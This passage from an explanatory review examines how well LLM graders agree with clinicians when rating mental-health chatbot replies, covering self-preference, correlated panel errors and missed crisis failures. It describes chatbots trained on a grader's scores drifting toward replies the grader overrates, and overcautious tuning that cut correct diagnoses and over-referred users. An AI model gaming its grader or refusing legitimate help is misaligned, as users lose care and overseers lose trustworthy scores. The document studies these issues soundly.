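Nine language models then rated the same answers using the same criteria. Most were more generous than the experts, as graders also were on MentalAlign-70k and SIRI-2. Their toxicity ratings were a more serious problem. The rubric counts dismissive and stigmatizing language as toxic, but all nine models gave every source the lowest toxicity scores, even the therapists, whom the experts had rated at 2.56. Correcting for leniency cannot fix this because every answer got the same score.

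The experts also marked the sentences they objected to. Li, Yao and colleagues asked the graders to do the same and compared their marks with the sentences that at least two of the five experts had marked. Most graders found none of the toxic or factually incorrect sentences, though some caught a few cases of unauthorized medical advice. Finding none is a very poor result, even though two experts is a low threshold and the other three may have seen nothing wrong. Since at least two of the five experts marked each of these sentences, the experts marked at least 40% of them on average.

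The evidence that graders rank chatbots wrongly is weaker. Li, Yao and colleagues emphasize that every grader placed Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the experts placed it below. But the experts' averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4. Of the graders, GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ranking, so newer models may rank chatbots better. Like the other graders, though, GPT-5 missed the toxicity.

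In a second part of the study, GPT-4.1 checked 3,240 answers for particular failures, such as recommending a specific medication. A mental-health professional reviewed 96 of its labels and agreed with 72.9%. This is modest agreement for yes/no questions that came with a definition and an example.

Both CounselBench and the paper by Reese and colleagues cite an earlier warning from Szymanski and colleagues (2024), who had experts and graders choose the better of two answers. The graders' overall preferences matched dietitians' 68% of the time and clinical psychologists' 64% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

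Since then, many researchers have replaced overall preferences with specific criteria, which may have raised agreement as much as the newer models did. GPT-4o was already available in 2024, and with VERA-MH's detailed form it matched a clinician about as often as another clinician did. The 64% is therefore a poor estimate of what a grader can do today with a good rubric. CounselBench shows that broad safety ratings can still fail badly, even with later models.

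The same grader can be strict on one dimension and lenient on another. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was more severe than the clinicians' consensus in 6.6% of ratings overall and less severe in another 6.6%. On whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, it was more severe in 13.3% and less severe in 5.3%. On whether the chatbot asked about suicide risk, it was more severe in 6.6% and less severe in 10.5%, so a single correction for leniency would fix neither dimension.

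### Grading a model's own family

A grader and a chatbot that run on the same model may make the same mistake. If the model treats "Are you safe right now?" as a direct question about suicide, the chatbot will ask it and the grader will count it as one.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins first tested graders on tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured how often a grader marked a criterion as met when the reply had failed it. On coding problems, GPT-5 did this 20 times as often for its own answers as for those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 1.8 times as often. The factor of 20 exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all its verdicts and so seldom overrated other models' code.

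On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies four to five points too high out of 100, after correction for its general leniency or strictness. The small Gemma-4B model overrated its own replies by nearly 11 points and those of two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8. But GPT-5 slightly underrated GPT-oss-120B, which is from the same family, so a model's preference for its own replies doesn't always extend to related models. The Llama and Claude graders showed little or no self-preference.

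These HealthBench figures use the majority vote of five language models as the standard, with no physicians involved. Where GPT-5 graded its own replies more favorably than the majority did, some of its grades may therefore have been correct. The method probably understates self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, because both were among the five.

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and communication than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe something undesirable. A rubric for people in crisis contains many criteria of both kinds.

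A model therefore shouldn't be the only grader of replies from its own family. Bentley and colleagues give the same advice, and Reese and colleagues chose graders from families that hadn't written any of the replies. Using a grader from another family removes one source of shared errors, but graders from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three graders are each right 85% of the time. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 85% of the time if they all make the same errors, in which case adding the second and third graders doesn't improve accuracy.

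Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes, using a standard formula:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of ρ, the graders are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent votes. In one test, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors, measured against the majority view of 100 people, had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.6 votes.

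The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine graders with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though Kohli picked the best model using the same results, which favors it.

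Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies. The table shows results for a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and for a mixed panel of 11 that added three Gemini models and five small open models.

| Panel and dataset | Average accuracy of members | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
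| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three leading models, general replies | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of 11, general replies | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Three leading models, safety comparisons | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of 11, safety comparisons | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the safety comparisons, the three leading models did worse as a panel than they did individually on average. Adding weaker models that made different errors helped on those comparisons, but on the general replies the three leading models did better without them. A developer therefore can't use the number of effective votes to predict which panel will be more accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing panels on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

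Some of these shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every grader that gives the right answer is marked wrong at the same time. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three graders with 92% measured accuracy otherwise erred independently, their errors would still correlate at about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 for the three leading models on general replies, so wrong labels could account for a large part of that correlation. Wrong labels could also inflate the correlation on mental-health responses, especially where clinicians disagree.

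A majority vote helps most when the graders are about equally accurate and make different errors. The panel in Reese and colleagues' study did no better than Gemini alone, possibly because Qwen and Kimi were less accurate than Gemini but could outvote it. A panel of three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also never beat the most accurate single grader. On HealthBench items that a cheaper, specialized grader got wrong, the three models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

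Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another language model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of language models caught 87% of them, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. If the two methods missed errors independently, together they would miss about 4% (0.13 × 0.29), close to the 3% they actually missed. However, combining the methods also combines their false alarms. For mental-health replies, a simple program could check whether a crisis line number is valid in the user's country, but it couldn't judge whether a reply embellishes a delusion.

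Disagreement between graders can also show where human reviewers should look. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked medical claims, and a second disputed some that the first had accepted. Experts found that 27.3% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. The experts reviewed only 100 claims and found five errors, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The method also can't find errors that both models make.

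### Repeating the same error

GPT-4o gave nearly identical results in five runs on VERA-MH, which showed that rerunning a grader can leave most of its mistakes in place. If errors on five runs correlate at 0.95, the runs count as only 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 effective votes.

Reese and colleagues ran each grader 25 times, and Kimi's average kappa was only 0.56. Repeated runs made the estimate of Kimi's agreement more precise but did not make Kimi a better grader.

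Developers can make a grader highly repeatable just by setting its "temperature" to zero, which removes most of the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. The grader then tends to give the same answer each time, whether or not the answer is right.

Training a new copy of the same model doesn't remove the shared errors either. Hossain and colleagues trained two graders from the same Qwen model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two graders' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

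A grader must be repeatable, because one that often scores the same response differently can't agree closely with clinicians, and its noise can hide a real difference between two versions of a chatbot. Even a consistent error distorts that comparison unless both versions trigger it equally often.

### New chatbots and trained chatbots

A grader's agreement with clinicians can depend heavily on which chatbot's replies it grades. The GPT-4o grader had an alpha of 0.92 with the clinicians' consensus (95% interval 0.87–0.96) on the 30 VERA-MH conversations in which GPT-4o was the chatbot. Its alpha was 0.71 (0.59–0.81) on the 30 conversations with Gemini 3. If the labels were equally varied for both chatbots, the grader would have differed from the consensus on about 6% of ratings for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 3.

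Self-preference could contribute to this difference but probably isn't the main cause. Bentley and colleagues found similar differences with the other three graders, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations. During practice, raters were less consistent on chatbots that wrote longer replies with more parts. Such replies give a rater more to weigh and more chances to miss a failure. The mix of labels may also have differed between the chatbots, which would affect alpha even if the grader was equally accurate on both.

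GPT-4o's overall alpha of 0.81 is an average over three chatbots. A developer whose chatbot writes like Gemini 3 should expect an alpha closer to 0.71, and a new chatbot may fail in ways that none of the three did. A grader that misses more failures in one chatbot's replies than in another's can also distort a comparison between them. A developer therefore needs clinicians to check a sample of a new chatbot's replies before relying on the grader's scores.

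Training a chatbot on the grader's scores creates a harder version of this problem, because it can make the grader's mistakes more common. In an invented example, 100 replies to users who hint at suicide fall into three groups before training:

| Reply | Number before training | Number after training | Clinician | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts | 60 | 50 | Met | Met |
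| Asks only "Are you safe right now?" | 5 | 50 | Not met | Met |
| Asks neither | 35 | 0 | Not met | Not met |

Before training, the grader agrees with the clinician on 95 of the 100 replies. Training removes the replies that ask neither question, because they earn no reward. The direct question and the vague one earn the same reward, so training favors neither, and here the chatbot ends up using each half the time. The grader's score rises from 65% to 100%, while the clinician's falls from 60% to 50%. Agreement falls to 50%, although the grader hasn't changed.

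Training a chatbot to score well with a grader can make the replies that the grader overrates more common. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed this up when a model grades its own family, though they didn't test it. A milder version can happen without any training if developers keep revising a chatbot's instructions until the grader's score improves. In either case, the original validation covered replies that the chatbot no longer writes. Clinicians need to rate a fresh sample, ideally including the kinds of replies that have become more common, because a mistake that affected 5 replies in 100 during validation may now affect half of them.

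## How overall agreement can hide failure on crisis cases

Most collections of chatbot conversations contain few crisis cases, in which the user shows signs of suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis or another emergency. Overall agreement between a grader and clinicians therefore depends mainly on the ordinary conversations. In the invented example below, clinicians and a grader judge 1,000 replies, 50 of them to users in crisis.

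| | Routine | Crisis | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe according to clinicians | 190 | 20 | 210 |
| Unsafe replies the grader catches | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Safe replies the grader wrongly flags | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Percent agreement | 97.4% | 52% | 95.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 40% | 90% |

The overall kappa of 0.85 counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale. But in the crisis cases, the grader flags 40% of the unsafe replies (8 of 20) and 40% of the safe ones (12 of 30), so a flagged reply is no more likely to be unsafe than an unflagged one.

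The crisis cases have little effect on overall kappa. It would be 0.93 if the grader judged all 50 correctly, and still 0.78 if it got all 50 wrong, calling every unsafe reply safe and every safe reply unsafe. Li and colleagues found the same median kappa, 0.78, for healthcare graders.

This problem differs from the kappa paradox because unsafe replies aren't rare here (21% of the sample) and kappa correctly describes the sample as a whole. Macro F1, at 0.93, also hides the failure, which is visible only when the crisis cases are scored separately.

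### VERA-MH's missed high-harm ratings

Nearly all of VERA-MH's conversations involve some suicide risk, so routine cases can't outweigh the crisis cases. But its overall alpha of 0.81 is calculated from mild and severe labels pooled across five dimensions.

Bentley and colleagues count 61 underestimates, in which GPT-4o chose "best practice" or "suboptimal" and a clinician chose "high potential for harm". These are 4.5% of the 1,350 pairs of ratings. But GPT-4o could miss a serious failure only where a clinician had used the high-harm label, which happened 322 times. The underestimates are 19% of those cases.

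The real share of misses is higher, because the count of 61 excludes pairs in which GPT-4o gave the label "not relevant". GPT-4o gave the high-harm label 98 times, which makes 294 pairs when each rating is compared with three clinicians' ratings. In 53 of these pairs, the clinician chose "best practice" or "suboptimal", so GPT-4o and a clinician agreed on high harm in at most 241. GPT-4o therefore missed at least 81 of the clinicians' 322 high-harm ratings, or 25%. At least 20 of these misses must have been "not relevant" labels, which GPT-4o usually gave because it detected no suicide risk in the conversation.

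Based on the published counts, a second clinician also disagreed with a clinician's high-harm rating between 10% and 28% of the time. So GPT-4o missed high-harm ratings either about as often as a second clinician did or considerably more often, even though overall it agreed with clinicians as much as they agreed with each other.

The clinicians' consensus used the high-harm label 106 times, and the four graders' sensitivity to that label ranged from 77% to 85%, which Bentley and colleagues call moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall alpha (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity, missing 24 of the 106. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but the highest sensitivity, missing 16. A developer who chose the grader with the highest alpha would therefore have chosen the one that missed the most high-harm labels. The difference of eight labels could be chance, but it fits the two graders' general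 severity. When they disagreed with the consensus, GPT-5.2 was more often harsher and Sonnet 4.5 was more often milder.

The results by dimension show a larger gap. The table gives the number of high-harm labels on each dimension.

| Dimension | Clinicians (270 ratings each) | GPT-4o (90 ratings each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects possible risk | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Asks about risk | 145 (54%) | 45 (50%) |
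| Guides the user to human help | 134 (50%) | 50 (56%) |
| Keeps the conversation supportive | 2 (1%) | 0 |
| Respects the limits of an AI | 37 (14%) | 3 (3%) |

Of the clinicians' 322 high-harm ratings, 279 concern asking about risk or guiding the user to help. The graders' sensitivity of 77–85% therefore mostly describes how well they notice that a chatbot left something out.

On the dimension of respecting the limits of an AI, clinicians gave the high-harm label 27 times because the chatbot diagnosed the user and 10 times because it shared information about suicide methods. GPT-4o gave the label three times, which can match at most 9 of those 37 ratings, so it missed at least three quarters of them. The clinicians' alpha on this dimension was 0.74, close to their overall figure, so disagreement among them probably doesn't explain the misses.

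Most of these misses must have been diagnoses. GPT-4o flagged one conversation for a diagnosis, while the clinicians' 27 ratings amount to about nine conversations. It flagged two for sharing methods, and the clinicians' ten ratings amount to about three. GPT-4o may well have been good at catching responses that shared methods, the more dangerous failure, but three conversations are far too few to show that.

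### Are crisis cases harder to grade?

The grader in the example is invented, and its failure on crisis cases is an assumption. The evidence on real graders is mixed, and some of it suggests that the most obvious emergencies are easier for them.

The first version of Bentley and colleagues' paper, which covers the same 90 conversations, reports GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus separately for each level of user suicide risk. The descriptions come from the clinicians' rating form.

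| Suicide risk | Description | Alpha (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No current or recent suicidal thoughts | 0.33 (0.08–0.54) |
| Low | Passive thoughts only, such as being better off dead | 0.83 (0.75–0.90) |
| High | Active thoughts, but no concrete plan or clear intent to act soon | 0.77 (0.68–0.84) |
| Imminent | A plan, access to a method and intent to act soon | 0.90 (0.81–0.97) |

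In the published paper, Bentley and colleagues also report higher agreement when clinicians rated the risk as imminent or the user as very open about it. They warn that the subgroups are small. Each of the ten user profiles produced nine conversations, so the "none" row covers only one profile, an invented man after a breakup, and the "imminent" row covers at most three. The mix of labels may also differ between rows, which would affect alpha.

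Still, agreement could plausibly be higher when a user is at imminent risk. VERA-MH's rubric has specific requirements for that situation, such as encouraging the user to be with another person and to move away from anything they might use to harm themselves. When a user states a plan, raters have little doubt that these requirements apply.

Clinicians in other studies found crisis cases harder. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm. Their average deviation was 0.55 points for severe symptoms, 0.51 for mild and 0.50 for moderate. On HealthBench, physicians disputed emergency-referral criteria slightly more often than other criteria.

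These results don't directly contradict VERA-MH's, because they measure agreement among clinicians, while VERA-MH's figures by risk level compare a grader with a consensus. The rubrics may also explain part of the difference. The psychiatrists used broad five-point scales, so each had to decide how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, whereas VERA-MH's rubric largely specifies this for its raters.

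### Veiled and intermediate risk

The hard cases may instead be those in the middle, where the user is neither clearly safe nor clearly in danger. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that chatbots match experts at the extremes of suicide risk but fail to distinguish the levels in between.

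Their strongest evidence is a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, separate from the SIRI-2 study. Researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot, for 9,000 responses. Experts had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. For the levels in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not track the experts' risk levels.

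The review's evidence on the extremes is less consistent than its conclusion suggests. In a study of veterans, Lauderdale and colleagues found that chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high.

This evidence concerns how chatbots answer questions or rate a patient's risk, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Grading is a different task, because the grader has a rubric with instructions to look for risk and can read the whole conversation. VERA-MH's results do dip at the "high" level, where users have active suicidal thoughts but no clear plan. However, the dip could be chance, or it could come from veiled language instead of intermediate risk, because at least two of the high-risk profiles called for a user who is reluctant to disclose.

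To separate the effect of severity from that of directness, researchers would need conversations in which users express every level of risk both openly and indirectly. Jafari and colleagues wrote their user messages this way, crossing three levels of severity with three of directness, and released psychiatrists' ratings of the replies. Running a grader on those replies would show whether it disagrees with psychiatrists more when the risk is severe or when the user only hints at it, although the psychiatrists' disagreement with each other would make the result noisy.

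### What "Between Help and Harm" validated

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for different kinds of crisis, so it is a useful check on whether researchers validate graders in the same detail. The team collected 2,044 user messages from public datasets and had five chatbots answer each one three times. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis" and then scored the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

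It gave the lowest score to 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm, but to only 0.35% of GPT-5-nano's replies to messages about suicidal thoughts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such rare failures matter more than average scores, because a single harmful reply could be catastrophic.

However, their check of the grader's scores pools all the categories. Two human raters scored a sample of replies, and GPT-4o-mini was within one point of them 84.2% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the two raters with each other. Gaps of two points or more were therefore about three times as common between the grader and the raters as between the two raters.

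The published percentages fit a sample of 190 replies, which would mean about 30 scores were off by two or more points. If the sample had the same mix as the full set of messages, about 115 replies were to users with no crisis, 35 concerned suicidal thoughts, 13 self-harm and only two violent thoughts. Any number of the 30 large errors, from none to all, could have been in the crisis cases. In the main results, about 1% of replies received the lowest score, and if harmful replies were as rare in the sample, it contained about two. The validation therefore gives almost no evidence on whether GPT-4o-mini can recognize a harmful reply, which is the paper's main concern.

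To validate the sorting step, four experts labeled 206 messages. GPT-4o-mini's average kappa with them was 0.65, higher than the experts' 0.55 with each other, but it did worse than the experts on risk-taking behavior. When one expert gave a message that label, another called it "no crisis" 36% of the time, compared with 52% between GPT-4o-mini and an expert. Risk-taking messages were under 1% of the main dataset, so the 52% probably comes from very few cases, and it had little effect on the overall kappa. Suicidal thoughts and self-harm caused far less confusion.

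Sorting errors can affect the scores, because the grader judged each reply by the standards for the category assigned to the message. If a risky message were sorted as "no crisis", the grader would judge the reply by standards for a user who isn't in danger.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also observed that all five chatbots struggled with indirect messages, such as a factual question about overdoses from someone who may be planning one. The chatbots sometimes answered as if the question were neutral, even though models could label the same message as a sign of crisis when asked to. This is a reason to expect graders to do better than chatbots on indirect messages, because graders are asked to look for risk. But the study found these failures among replies that its own grader, GPT-4o-mini, had scored. If GPT-4o-mini also missed the risk in some messages, it would have given good scores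 to harmful replies, and those failures would have gone unnoticed.

### How many unsafe replies a study needs

Sensitivity depends only on the replies that clinicians call unsafe, so even a study of thousands of replies can estimate it very imprecisely. The table shows 95% intervals for a grader that catches 90% of the unsafe replies in samples of different sizes.

| Unsafe replies | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
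| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 300 | 270 | 86–93% |

A test with 20 unsafe replies can give the same result for a grader that misses 30% of unsafe replies and one that misses 3%.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a grader misses a share m of unsafe replies, the chance that it catches all 300 in a sample is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when m is 1%, so a grader that catches all 300 could still plausibly miss one unsafe reply in a hundred. These calculations assume that the replies are independent. Thirty replies to the same simulated user provide less evidence than thirty replies to different users.

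The VERA-MH team chose its sample size to measure overall agreement, not sensitivity. According to the first version of Bentley and colleagues' paper, the team used 90 conversations so that the interval for the overall alpha would be less than 0.10 wide. The published interval for agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus was slightly wider, at 0.12. The 106 high-harm labels are enough to estimate overall sensitivity roughly, but not to estimate it for each kind of failure or level of risk.

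The problem gets worse as chatbots improve, because harmful replies become rarer. At GPT-5-nano's rate of 0.35%, researchers would need about 29,000 replies to suicidal users to find 100 harmful ones. They can get harmful replies faster by using older or weaker chatbots or by writing the replies themselves, but these may be more blatant than current chatbots' failures. Testing a grader on them could therefore overestimate its sensitivity to the failures of current chatbots.

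### Oversampling and weighting back

The most direct remedy is to include more crisis cases than would occur naturally. Suppose the clinicians in the invented example still read 1,000 replies, but half are crisis cases. They would find about 200 unsafe crisis replies, and a grader that performs as before would catch 80 of them. Sensitivity would still be 40%, but its interval would narrow from 22–61% to 33–47%.

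Overall agreement in the new sample is only 74.7%, which doesn't describe ordinary use. To estimate agreement there, researchers weight each group by its natural share:

overall agreement = 0.05 × 52% + 0.95 × 97.4% = 95.1%

To get an overall kappa, developers need to weight the four counts in the table and calculate kappa from the weighted counts, because averaging the two groups' kappas gives 0.87 instead of 0.85. The weights depend on how common crisis cases are, which developers can estimate only roughly. Weighting also brings back the reassuring overall figure, so developers have to report the crisis result next to it.

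Oversampling makes the estimates for routine replies somewhat less precise, because the sample includes about 100 unsafe ones instead of 190. Finding crisis cases without biasing the test is a more serious problem. If researchers choose replies that the grader has flagged, they leave out the ones it missed, and sensitivity looks too high. If they search for words like "suicide", they leave out users who only hint at suicide.

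In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, a study of general medicine, Afrasyab (2026) handled the selection well. The grader, GPT-5.4-nano, looked for answers that gave a definite diagnosis or treatment without enough information. The first two samples for clinicians contained too few unsafe answers to estimate sensitivity, so Afrasyab drew a third from the kinds of questions and instructions likely to produce them, without looking at the grader's labels. Even so, the clinicians considered only six of the 72 answers unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six, but with so few cases the interval for its sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%.

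### Sensitivity needs a false-alarm rate

GPT-5.4-nano also flagged about 45% of the answers that the clinicians considered safe, which is its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is uninformative without this rate because a grader can reach any sensitivity by flagging more answers.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows the same trade-off in mental health. Two experts judged whether the counselor's behavior in 100 dialogues was harmful, and an LLM grader caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues they called harmful. Percent agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together, these figures imply that most of the dialogues were harmful and that the grader wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones. The paper correctly concludes that the grader reliably detects harm, but the grader would be poor at telling a good chatbot from a mediocre one.

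False alarms cause problems beyond wasted review. Afrasyab tested an instruction telling chatbots to hold back when information was missing. The instruction cut unsafe answers from 49% to 25%, as graded by GPT-5.4-nano. But on cases with enough information, correct diagnoses fell from 80% to 50%. A mental-health chatbot tuned to satisfy an overcautious grader might similarly refer people to a crisis line when they mention only a bad week.

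A useful report would therefore give sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each level of risk, with uncertainty intervals and the number of replies used to calculate each figure. The invented grader would have 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate on routine replies, but 40% for both on crisis replies. With many subgroups, some will look bad by chance, so researchers should choose the groups before they see the results.

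### Counting severe misses more heavily

A missed suicide plan and an unnecessary flag lower percent agreement by the same amount. Suppose a second, more cautious grader judges the same 1,000 replies. It catches 18 of the 20 unsafe crisis replies, compared with the first grader's 8, and the same 180 unsafe routine replies, but its false alarms rise from 27 to 65. Its agreement is 92.3% and its kappa is 0.79, both lower than the first grader's.

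The cautious grader misses ten fewer unsafe crisis replies but raises 38 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing an unsafe crisis reply is at least 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio most clinicians would probably accept for a safety test. A developer can build such a ratio into the score by giving each kind of error its own penalty.

The ratio of the penalty for missed crises to the penalty for false alarms is a value judgment, and agreement data can't determine it. If the penalty for misses is extreme, a grader that flags everything will score best. Developers should publish the penalties they chose along with the raw counts, so others can apply different ones.

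### Split votes and human review

A consensus label can hide a clinician's warning. Bentley and colleagues' counts imply that in 31 of the 450 cases, the clinicians split two to one between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Majority voting gave each of these cases a single label that doesn't show the disagreement.

Researchers can keep each clinician's vote and report the grader's results separately for unanimous and split cases. A miss when all three clinicians voted high harm is much stronger evidence against a grader than a miss when they were divided. A safety team could also look more closely at any case with even one high-harm vote. This approach requires at least three clinicians to read every case, and the unanimous group may contain few unsafe replies.

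Jafari and colleagues recommend using disagreement among experts to decide which replies need human oversight, and the same approach can guide routine grading. In the invented example, sending all 50 crisis replies (5% of the total) to clinicians would remove 12 of the grader's 22 misses. But this requires identifying the crisis cases first. If an automatic filter overlooks the ten users who only hint at suicide, the grader will still score the replies to them, which may be the ones it scores least accurately.

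Running graders repeatedly and comparing them can identify some doubtful replies, but not the unsafe replies that every grader misses in every run. To find those, clinicians have to read some replies that no grader flagged, which is slow. In the example, a random tenth of the 950 routine replies would contain, on average, one of the ten unsafe replies that the grader missed.
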